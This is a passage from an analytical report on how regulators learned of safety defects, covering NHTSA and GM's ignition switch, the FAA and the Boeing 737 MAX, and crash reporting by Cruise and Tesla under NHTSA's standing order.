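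By then NHTSA had evidence from two fatal crashes of 2005 Cobalts. In the first, in July 2005, its crash investigators had found that the switch was in "accessory" and the airbags had not deployed. Their April 2007 report on the second, in Wisconsin, listed movement of the switch as a possible cause of the airbag failure. The defects office said its staff never reviewed that report. Two of its employees read the file containing the trooper's report, but neither noted his finding. One saw that the switch had been in "accessory" but attributed the failure to the delay between the car's first and last impacts.

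The trooper had reached his conclusion without access to GM's engineers, working from a wrecked car and NHTSA's public website. On the site he found five complaints of Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain.

After the panel's decision, NHTSA's head of enforcement wrote that the case looked like one "we want to jump on". The screener who had made the proposal was supposed to monitor the case, but he left the agency in 2008 and his manager did not reassign the task.

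New complaints led another screener to reconsider the proposal in February 2010. He dropped it when the airbag specialist found that the complaint rate was falling. That month, two employees read a report on a third fatal Cobalt crash in which the switch had been in "accessory". Neither reported its findings. One said screening was not his job. The other could not remember reading the report but said he would have noted only issues in his own area of engines, power trains and speed control.

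NHTSA used the complaint rate to estimate probability, which worked poorly here. Airbags fail to open for many reasons, and owners complain even after crashes in which they are not supposed to open. The Cobalts were unusual because of the position of the switch, which a complaint rate does not capture. The manager who oversaw proposals also wanted a root cause before he would recommend an investigation, although NHTSA's lawyers thought that severity plus either frequency or a cause was enough to force a recall. Yet his staff rarely compelled information from a manufacturer until an investigation was open. NHTSA therefore expected its screeners to find the cause without the firm's records, which is close to the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe for internal AI systems.

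### What GM withheld and what NHTSA missed

NHTSA published its own review, *NHTSA's Path Forward*, in June 2015. According to the National Law Review, the agency admitted that a key failing was not understanding how the car's systems interacted. Staff had not realised that the airbags lost power when the switch was in "accessory". But the agency also blamed GM. Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015) reports that GM gave NHTSA scant answers and claimed legal privilege, and that the agency did not challenge this.

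GM had information that NHTSA lacked. When NHTSA (2014) investigated the late recall, it found that a supplier had told GM as early as 2009 that the Cobalt's airbags would not work unless the ignition was on. GM also knew that it had changed the switch. If it had told NHTSA about the change, investigators could have compared cars built before and after it, which would have been a very good natural experiment.

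Congress split along party lines over who was to blame. The Republican majority's inquiry concluded that NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a possible defect by 2007, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). Two senior Democrats replied that GM had all the information NHTSA had and "also knew much, much more", Fleet Management Weekly reported.

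These claims are compatible. Most of what GM withheld would have helped NHTSA interpret crashes it already knew about. A clear letter from GM in 2007 explaining when the airbags lost power would probably have settled the matter, but NHTSA could also have asked GM or tested a Cobalt itself. Of the four lags, the reporting lag for the trooper's finding was about four months, and the recognition lag then lasted until the recall. GM's silence lengthened the recognition lag but was not its only cause.

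NHTSA may not have needed the airbag link to justify a recall. In a letter to the agency, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that stalling alone had been the subject of well over 300 safety recalls. Owners had described the stalling to NHTSA in detail since 2003, and a recall for that reason would have fixed the airbag problem too. In April 2014, the Department of Transportation defended NHTSA by saying that the agency had examined the airbag data several times and found too little evidence, but I don't think this explains why it did not seek a recall over the stalling.

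The main inquiries each examined either the regulator or GM, not both. The inspector general's auditors did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything it should have. Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but he chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) objected that he had not considered how GM handled its early-warning reports of deaths and injuries. The Department of Justice, by contrast, charged GM with concealing the defect.

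### Does announcing an investigation encourage concealment?

NHTSA announces every defect investigation it opens. Its British counterpart, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, tells the public only if it finds a defect, because it believes manufacturers cooperate more when false alarms stay private. Cho and colleagues built a model to compare the two policies.

The game is between a manufacturer that maximises its expected profit and a regulator that maximises social welfare, which includes that profit.

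1. The manufacturer receives a private signal that its car may be defective. If the prior probability of a defect is *P* and the signal's reliability is *ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability after a bad signal is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*P*.
2. The manufacturer reports the signal, as the law requires, or conceals it.
3. If it reports, the regulator decides whether to investigate at once. An investigation that finds a defect leads to a recall, and the manufacturer compensates customers in full.
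4. If there is no immediate investigation and the defect is real, complaints may prompt one later, and the chance of this rises with the expected harm. A later investigation may also expose the concealment, for which the manufacturer pays a penalty.

Under the US policy, an open investigation lowers the car's value to buyers by the full harm a defective car would be expected to cause, so some decide not to buy it.

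The paper's illustrative values come from Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration and include an expected harm of $125 for each defective car. Suppose *P* is 1% and *ρ* is 0.8, so that a bad signal means an 80% chance of a defect. The paper's formulas then give the following expected costs to the manufacturer per potential buyer.

| Manufacturer's choice | UK policy (confidential) | US policy (announced) |
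|---|---|---|
| Report, followed by an immediate investigation | $30.10 | $40.70 |
| Conceal | $33.10 | $35.10 |

The American manufacturer conceals the defect, while the British one reports it. Reporting costs the American manufacturer $40.70, of which $12.50 is revenue lost during the public investigation. Without that loss, reporting would be the cheaper choice in the United States too. If the investigation is still announced, the penalty for concealment would have to be nearly three times as large to change the manufacturer's decision.

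Neither the UK nor the US policy prevents concealment altogether. When the expected harm is small, the manufacturer can report a defect safely because the regulator will not investigate straight away. When it is very large, a later investigation is so likely that hiding the defect is not worth the risk. The manufacturer gains from concealment between these extremes, and the range extends to more harmful defects under the US policy. In the Toyota example, its upper limit is about $112 of expected harm under the UK policy and $152 under the US one. The US regulator is also more reluctant to investigate, because announcing an investigation hurts sales even if the car turns out to be sound.

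In the model, social welfare is higher under the UK policy than under the US policy, except for defects with extreme harm and recall costs. The result is more mixed for a safety regulator, because expected harm to consumers is lower under the UK policy when it leads to an immediate investigation that the US policy would have prevented. Otherwise, expected harm is usually higher under the UK policy, because buyers get no warning.

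The result depends on how strongly buyers react. In an extension where buyers allow for the chance that there is no defect, the US manufacturer's decision depends less on how reliable its signal is, though the main finding still holds. The model also treats the chance that complaints will prompt a later investigation as fixed. In practice, an announcement might lead other owners to come forward, which would make concealment riskier. The paper's only real-world evidence is anecdotal. It notes that the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain, but that could equally mean that American prosecutors are better at finding them.

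GM's case fits the model only loosely. The model's manufacturer is a single decision-maker who either reports or hides a signal, whereas GM sent NHTSA the crucial file without the explanation. NHTSA never opened an investigation of the switch before the recall, so it had none to announce. Fear of a public investigation may still have influenced GM's unhelpful answers.

The paper suggests several ways to keep some public warning while reducing the incentive to conceal. NHTSA could finish serious investigations faster, tell the public how likely a defect is, or keep an investigation confidential when the potential harm is large. It could also announce only the second, more thorough phase of each investigation.

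### Penalties and reforms

GM paid NHTSA a $35 million fine in May 2014, about $13 for each of the 2.6 million cars. GM also signed a consent order that required it to decide on recalls faster and make sure that employees reported safety concerns to management, according to Work Truck. GM dismissed 15 employees, set aside $625 million for victims and paid $900 million in 2015 to settle the criminal charge. In December 2015 Congress raised NHTSA's maximum fine from $35 million to $105 million.

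NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by June 2016. It began recording the panel's decisions and bringing its crash investigators to every panel meeting, so that their reports would no longer go unread. It also set up a system to link data from different sources on the same problem. Three outside experts advised on the changes for a year. NHTSA estimated that it needed 380 more staff and $90 million more in its budget, according to Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Promises Recall Process Overhaul*.

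Progress on expertise was slower. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. In 2021 NHTSA separately began requiring firms to report crashes of automated and driver-assistance cars (discussed below), with deadlines much shorter than the early-warning system's quarterly cycle.

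## The US aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. On both flights, software had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided within days of the first crash that Boeing had to redesign the software, whereas NHTSA had taken years to connect GM's ignition switch with the failed airbags. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the flaw would cause about 15 more crashes if it wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the redesign.

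*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of those months. The facts below come from it unless the text names another source.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Regulators can delegate inspection or approval work to a firm's own employees. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets employees of companies such as Boeing approve parts of an aircraft's design, according to Aerospace America. These employees check on the agency's behalf that the design meets FAA rules, but the company still pays them. The head of Boeing's delegated unit was also the vice president responsible for safety and compliance in its airliner business. An FAA office in Seattle oversaw the unit.

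Documents that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published after a hearing in December 2019 illustrate the daily work. In 2013 Boeing wanted to exempt the MAX from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts, including requirements to distinguish cautions from minor advisories and to prevent unnecessary alerts. The FAA asked for more justification. Boeing staff argued to a review board within the company's own delegated organisation that more than 75,000 pilots were used to the existing alerts. In a separate dispute over the rudder controls, the FAA told the delegated organisation to make sure that Boeing's reply complied with FAA rules before sending it.

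The arrangement saves the FAA work and uses people who know the aircraft well, but the person best placed to notice a gap in the firm's evidence works for the firm. A letter from US senator Charles Grassley cites the House investigation's finding that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but not with the agency, which left the FAA unaware of a problem its own representatives knew about.

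### What MCAS did, and who knew about the changes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and did so without a command from the pilots.

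The House committee also published slides prepared for Boeing's safety review board in November 2018 that explain how a false reading could bring down an aircraft.

1. A single faulty sensor reports a high angle of attack. MCAS used only the sensor linked to whichever flight computer was active.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement takes about nine seconds.
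3. The pilot can reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. If the sensor still reads high, MCAS starts again five seconds after the pilot's last correction.
4. If the pilot corrects each movement only partly, the errors add up until pulling back on the column can no longer raise the nose.

Pilots could stop the sequence by turning off the stabiliser's electric control with two cut-out switches. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

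Boeing first designed its MCAS software for wind-up turns (steep, tightening turns). During test flights, Boeing extended the software to near-stalls in level flight and gave it significantly more power to push the nose down. Boeing did not submit certification documents on these changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), summarizing a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Courthouse News adds that FAA flight-test staff heard about the changes but the engineers certifying the aircraft did not. After the redesign, Boeing left the earlier MCAS limits in its table of possible failures and did not repeat its analysis of combined failures.

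In a flight simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could not find any record of having given it to the FAA. In June 2016 a Boeing employee wrote that he saw no safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

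The FAA had some information about MCAS before certification. In March 2016 it agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The staff who set training requirements had heard that the software operated far outside normal flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that information about MCAS was "so fragmented" and went to such disconnected groups that its implications were hard to recognise. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, HSToday reported. Boeing's failure to report the changes to MCAS properly therefore contributed to the misunderstanding, as did the FAA's failure to pass on what it had heard.

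### From the first crash to the second

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency order to pilots and decides that Boeing must redesign MCAS |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 15 November | Boeing's safety review board classes the fault as a threat to the aircraft, after treating it as an "other" safety issue on 6 November |
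| 3 December | FAA staff prepare a risk calculation |
| 11 December | An FAA review board considers the calculation |
| 17 December | Boeing tells the FAA which MCAS failures it did not analyse before certification |
| 8 February 2019 | A draft FAA review finds that Boeing broke no rules |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX |

The emergency order told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without their command, and listed nine signs that might accompany it. FAA engineers had named the MCAS software in a draft, but the agency removed the reference because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, told the House committee that the signs were too general to identify an MCAS failure and differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.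 She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

Most MAX pilots learned of MCAS from a message Boeing sent on 10 November, after many requests from airlines. So for the first days after the crash, the FAA and Boeing had safety information that pilots lacked, even though the safety of the aircraft depended on those pilots. On 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that new software might take about six weeks.

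### The calculation of December 2018

The FAA estimates the danger of a known defect with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). For a failure that occurs at random rather than through wear, the calculation multiplies the amount of flying by the rate of the failure and the chance that it ends in a crash. In simplified form,

expected crashes = *N* × *L* × *f* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of aircraft, *L* their life in years, *f* the number of false activations per aircraft per year, and *c* the share of crews that fail to respond correctly. Expected deaths are then the number of crashes multiplied by the people on board, plus an allowance for people on the ground.

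The FAA expected an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, and assumed that one crew in 100 would fail. It estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths on these assumptions, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The estimate assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. Dividing the deaths by the crashes and by 1.05 gives about 181 people per aircraft, which is reasonable for a MAX.

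If one false activation in 100 causes a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations, or roughly one a week across the full fleet.

FAA staff prepared the calculation, but Boeing's slides record that the company also calculated at least one input, the injury ratio, and sent its value to the FAA. This ratio converts the number of occupants into total deaths. Boeing also ran its own version of TARAM, using the 560 aircraft it expected to be in service before the software was ready. The assumption about crews mattered far more than the injury ratio, because *c* could plausibly be wrong by a factor of five or ten, while allowing for bystanders adds only 5% to the deaths. The inspector general later found that the FAA had no quantified data on pilots' reactions, according to HSToday.

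The expected number of crashes is proportional to *c*, the assumed share of failing crews, so raising *c* from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 multiplies it by five. The table also gives a rough estimate of the risk before the redesign. This estimate applies the average rate implied by the FAA's figures to Boeing's 560 aircraft for the eight months from the emergency order to July 2019, when the FAA expected the new software.

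| Crews assumed to fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Deaths over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one crash in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 2,921 | 4% |
| 5 in 100 | 77 | 14,600 | 18% |
| 10 in 100 | 154 | 29,200 | 33% |
| 25 in 100 | 385 | 73,000 | 63% |

The last column explains how the FAA could foresee 15 crashes and still let the aircraft fly. The FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety order, when the lifetime total exceeds 0.02. The total of 15.4 was 770 times that level, but the FAA had already issued a directive on 7 November. The form for its review board then proposed continued flights until airlines received the new software, because fleet risk was "sufficiently low". On the FAA's assumption about crews, the chance of a crash in that period was fairly small. If 5 in 100 crews failed, it was nearly one in five. The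 estimate in each row is probably somewhat high, because the fleet had reached only 387 aircraft by March.

The Lion Air crash gave some reason to doubt the assumption. The MAX had been in service for 17 months, and the fleet had never exceeded about 240 aircraft. At the rate implied by the FAA's calculation, the chance of a crash in that time was under 4%. The FAA could reply that its emergency order had left crews better prepared, but the calculation would then depend on how much the order had helped, and the order did not explain the system that was pushing the nose down.

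### Did the FAA lack information or accept the risk?

Boeing's test result from 2012 is the best evidence that missing information delayed the FAA. A trained test pilot had failed to respond in time, and the staff who assumed that 99 crews in 100 would succeed apparently did not know this. One failure cannot establish a failure rate, especially without the number of successful attempts, but knowing about it would have made the assumption hard to adopt without further tests. The review board had also considered the risk six days before Boeing's MCAS briefing on 17 December, when the company explained that it had not analysed certain sensor failures. The FAA completed another TARAM on 12 March, two days after the second crash, according to its statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

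There is also a good case that the FAA knew enough to act. The agency said in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* that it had been obvious from the start that an unsafe condition existed. House staff later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, whether the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for the redesigned MCAS had raised serious concerns. He said they had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. He agreed with the staff that the FAA had decided the changes could wait.

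The FAA's defence is that safety analyses often overstate the danger of a crash and that instructions to pilots would allow time for the redesign. A regulator cannot ground every aircraft with a defect, but the FAA could have taken lesser steps, such as naming MCAS in its order, requiring simulator sessions, or testing a sample of airline crews to find out how many could handle a false activation. Boeing was not the only organisation that could have run such a test, but nobody seems to have done so. The FAA did plan to test Boeing's training proposal for the new software in simulators at the company's Miami centre on 13 March 2019, but it grounded the fleet that day instead.

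Information also failed to move up within the FAA. Bahrami told the committee in December 2019 that he did not know the details of the TARAM result. In February 2019 he and colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off", although the TARAM calculation predicted a fatal crash about every two years. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known of the calculation. Junior staff had a figure that their superiors either did not see or did not pursue, as had happened at Japan's nuclear regulator.

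The House committee blamed regulatory capture as well as Boeing's lack of transparency. It noted that Bahrami had worked from 2013 to 2017 for a trade association that represents Boeing. However, he had no part in certifying the MAX, and having worked in both industry and government does not by itself show that he favoured the company. The inspector general's later review was less damning. HSToday reported that the FAA had followed its normal process for assessing risk after a crash, but that the guidance was more than a decade old.

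The FAA's delay in grounding the MAX after the second crash is hard to explain by a lack of warning alone. China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane by 12 March, but the FAA said that day that it had no basis for doing so. The next morning the Boeing vice president who had led the delegated unit called Bahrami with new evidence. A part found at the crash site showed that the flaps were up, the condition in which MCAS could activate, and the flight's path resembled Lion Air's. The FAA, which also had newly refined satellite data, grounded the fleet that afternoon. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports the inspector general's finding that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its staff.

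That explanation suggests the FAA applied an uneven standard of proof. It wanted detailed data before grounding the aircraft, but it had kept the MAX in service on an assumption about pilots that it had not measured. After 7 November it knew which system was dangerous and that Boeing had to change it, so most of the following four months were action lag. By not disclosing the 2012 test, Boeing probably made the wait look safer than it was. Disclosure might have led the staff to choose a higher failure rate, though Bahrami's answers give little reason to think he would have acted differently.

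### Reforms, and delegation after the door-plug accident

US accident investigators at the NTSB found that the crews in both crashes did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would, partly because they faced several alarms at once. In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA on the design assumptions and the clarity of cockpit alerts. When the FAA re-examined MCAS, it delegated none of the approval work to Boeing.

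In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their airliners, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the agency a say in which company employees may act on its behalf and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. The disclosure requirement would have covered MCAS, but it does not ensure that the right FAA engineer reads the information, which was also a problem with the MAX.

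The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended that the FAA take better account of uncertainty when it bases decisions on TARAM. Calculating results for a range of assumptions about crews would have shown the review board how uncertain the estimate of 15.4 crashes was. In 2023 the FAA accepted all seven recommendations from an inspector general's review that had criticised the agency's old guidance and its lack of data on pilots' behaviour.

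On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type within hours. It also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. The agency acted much faster than it had in 2018 and 2019, but the decision was also easier. The failed part was visible, airlines could inspect other aircraft for the same fault, and the FAA could judge the danger without estimating how pilots would react.

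The accident raised doubts about delegation again, this time in manufacturing. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, said it was time to "re-examine the delegation of authority", and the FAA considered having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections. That October the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production ineffective. It also found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return delegated powers it had taken away.

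In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished aircraft, for some 737 MAX and 787 jets. Boeing and the FAA would do the work in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare its own inspections with the company's. The FAA therefore still delegates some certification work to Boeing after the crashes and the door-plug accident, but supervises it more closely.

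The FAA has also continued to rely on unmeasured assumptions. In 2026 the inspector general reported on a MAX engine safety device that can let smoke into the cockpit, a hazard revealed by two incidents in 2023. Accident investigators had objected that the FAA's risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgement, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general urged the agency to tell pilots about the device and make sure airlines trained them for it, because flight simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke.

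## Crash reports from driverless and driver-assistance cars

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. Under Standing General Order 2021-01, a company must report a crash soon after hearing of it, whether or not it thinks its software was to blame. By contrast, GM's duty to notify the agency about the ignition switches it recalled in 2014 had depended on the company deciding that a defect existed. NHTSA now learns of many crashes it would otherwise have missed, but companies still control most of the evidence about them.

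### What companies must report

Before the order, NHTSA had few sources of prompt crash reports, and these were inconsistent across manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Its older early-warning system supplied quarterly counts that the agency couldn't trace to particular crashes. Police reports were of limited help because an officer at the scene often can't tell whether software was steering.

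NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed but requires a person to stay attentive. The table gives the order's current rules.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline after the company has notice |
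|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag opening, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Report if the car crashed alone or struck something | No report | 15th of the next month |

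A crash counts if the system was on during the impact or at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The car doesn't need to have hit anything if its driving allegedly contributed to someone else's collision.

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which NHTSA defines as information from any source and in any form, including news reports and lawsuits. It must report even if it has not verified the facts. This leaves much less to the company's judgement than the rule that applied to GM, but the deadline still runs from the date of notice, which often only the company knows. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

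NHTSA has amended the order three times, effective August 2021, May 2023 and June 2025. Earlier versions gave companies only one day to report some crashes. The latest amendment eased some of the duties but kept the order's basic structure, despite rumours that the new administration would repeal it, as the law firm Sidley described in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The reporting duty now lasts until April 2028. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called the reports "a primary source of information" about potential defects in these systems.

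Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives the full text, so the redactions mainly affect outside researchers, who might otherwise notice a pattern the agency missed. In 2026 Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected in particular to keeping the written accounts secret. Tesla had by then redacted every description of a crash involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, where Electrek (2026) counted at least 14 incidents since June 2025.

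### Who holds the logs and video

Under the order, NHTSA learns that a crash happened, but the company holds the car's logs and camera footage, which are usually the best evidence of why. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes fatal crashes, including one in which a Tesla turning left killed a teacher in Batavia. Tesla's own data established that the driver-assistance system was on, and Tesla held the video.

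NHTSA can demand such records once it opens an investigation, but getting them takes time. When it investigated traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, it asked Tesla for the software version involved in each incident, any warnings the driver received and a timeline starting 30 seconds before the incident. Tesla got more than one extension, and Electrek reported that the company was struggling with the volume of data.

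A new rule will require event data recorders, the devices that store a car's movements before a crash, to record more pre-crash data. *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026) reports that the requirement will phase in from September 2028 to September 2031. The added data will help investigators examine crashes they already know about, but it will not alert NHTSA to new ones.

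### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024).

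More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before a meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office the day after the crash, according to The Verge Today's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*. But some of them did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that those colleagues found out "on the fly" while watching the video.

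These details come from an inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In its summary of the findings, Cruise says that in meetings with officials on 3 October, its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. They did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three of the meetings.

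California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, gave a different account. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the inquiry, the DMV said that the video it saw ended before the dragging and that Cruise did not disclose the car's further movement. Both sides could be honest if the video stalled. Even so, any presenter who had just seen the car drag the woman could have told the DMV about it.

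Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, one filed the day after the crash and the other about ten days after it. A bad connection cannot explain these omissions. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its "30-Day Report". Company leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, which the Nissan had caused. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Cruise also failed to update its press statement after learning what had happened next.

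The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full footage.

| Days after the crash | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cruise briefs the DMV | Cruise briefs NHTSA and files a report that omits the dragging |
| 11 | The DMV receives the full footage | |
| About 14 | | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians |
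| 22 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | |
| About 30 | | Cruise mentions the dragging in a written report to NHTSA |
| About 36 | | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software |
| 364 | | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports |
| 409 | | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |

NHTSA opened its investigation before California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, but this did not take any cars off the road. The DMV could act faster because Cruise needed its permission to operate. NHTSA does not license cars before they go into use, so it generally has to establish a defect and press for a recall.

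The DMV took 11 days from receiving the footage to suspending the permits. If it had understood the dragging on 3 October and moved at the same pace, it would have acted around 14 October. But the DMV based the suspension on Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information as well as on the danger of the cars, so a frank briefing might have led to a milder order. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that its lawyers agreed.

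The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise offered the commission a settlement on 5 January 2024. A week later, an administrative law judge told the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request for approval, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). This gave the commission an account based on 88 interviews and more than 200,000 documents, which it could hardly have assembled so quickly itself. It later approved a penalty of $112,500.

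Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Smith points out that the inquiry's report does not cover GM's internal discussions and contains almost nothing on Cruise's dealings with its owner. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but according to Cruise's summary, that finding concerns the oral briefings of 3 October. In the later criminal case, Cruise admitted to filing a false written report to influence a federal investigation, so the inquiry's finding does not clear the company of all deception.

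### Tesla's late reports

Cruise left out what it knew had happened, but it is less clear what Tesla knew. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they occurred. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these reports. Tesla filed many in a single batch and others a few at a time. It told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault.

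If that is right, much of the delay was detection lag, the time before the company noticed the crashes. The order sets no deadline for that period, because a company has no duty to report a crash until it has notice of it. If Tesla's staff had heard about the crashes earlier from another source, such as an owner's complaint, the delay was reporting lag and the company broke the rules. NHTSA could not tell from the reports which kind of lag it was, so it asked Tesla when it first received notice of each crash.

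The agency also wanted to know whether there were crashes it had not heard of. It can tell when a report is late because the report includes the date of the crash, but it cannot tell from the data that a report is missing. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, NHTSA said it had received allegations that some crashes known from customers' claims "may not be reported", and it asked for a list.

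NHTSA reissued the letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), on 10 October. The agency dropped its request for a list and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that the company's own vehicle data do not support. NHTSA had also learned from a newspaper of a crash that killed four people, which Tesla reportedly blamed on a drunk driver, and asked why the company had not reported the crash.

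In the October letter, NHTSA also asked about the data fault. It requested a history of system outages since August 2021 and details of faulty communication parts in the cars, which may have kept crash data from reaching Tesla. Tesla had begun searching older data for crashes it had missed, and NHTSA asked it to confirm that this work was complete and to name any source from which reports might still be missing. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. As of autumn 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the audit or penalised the company.

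A separate investigation gives some idea of the consequences of the delays. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining whether Full Self-Driving could detect when sun glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites crash reports under the order as the reason for opening the case. One of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, killed someone. Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on a software update the next day.

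NHTSA opened the investigation 112 days after that report. If Tesla had reported within five days and the agency had taken the same 112 days to respond, the investigation would have started in late March 2024, about seven months earlier. Prompt reporting would probably have saved at most those seven months, since NHTSA was also relying on other crashes. The agency then spent 17 months on the first phase, longer than Tesla's delay.

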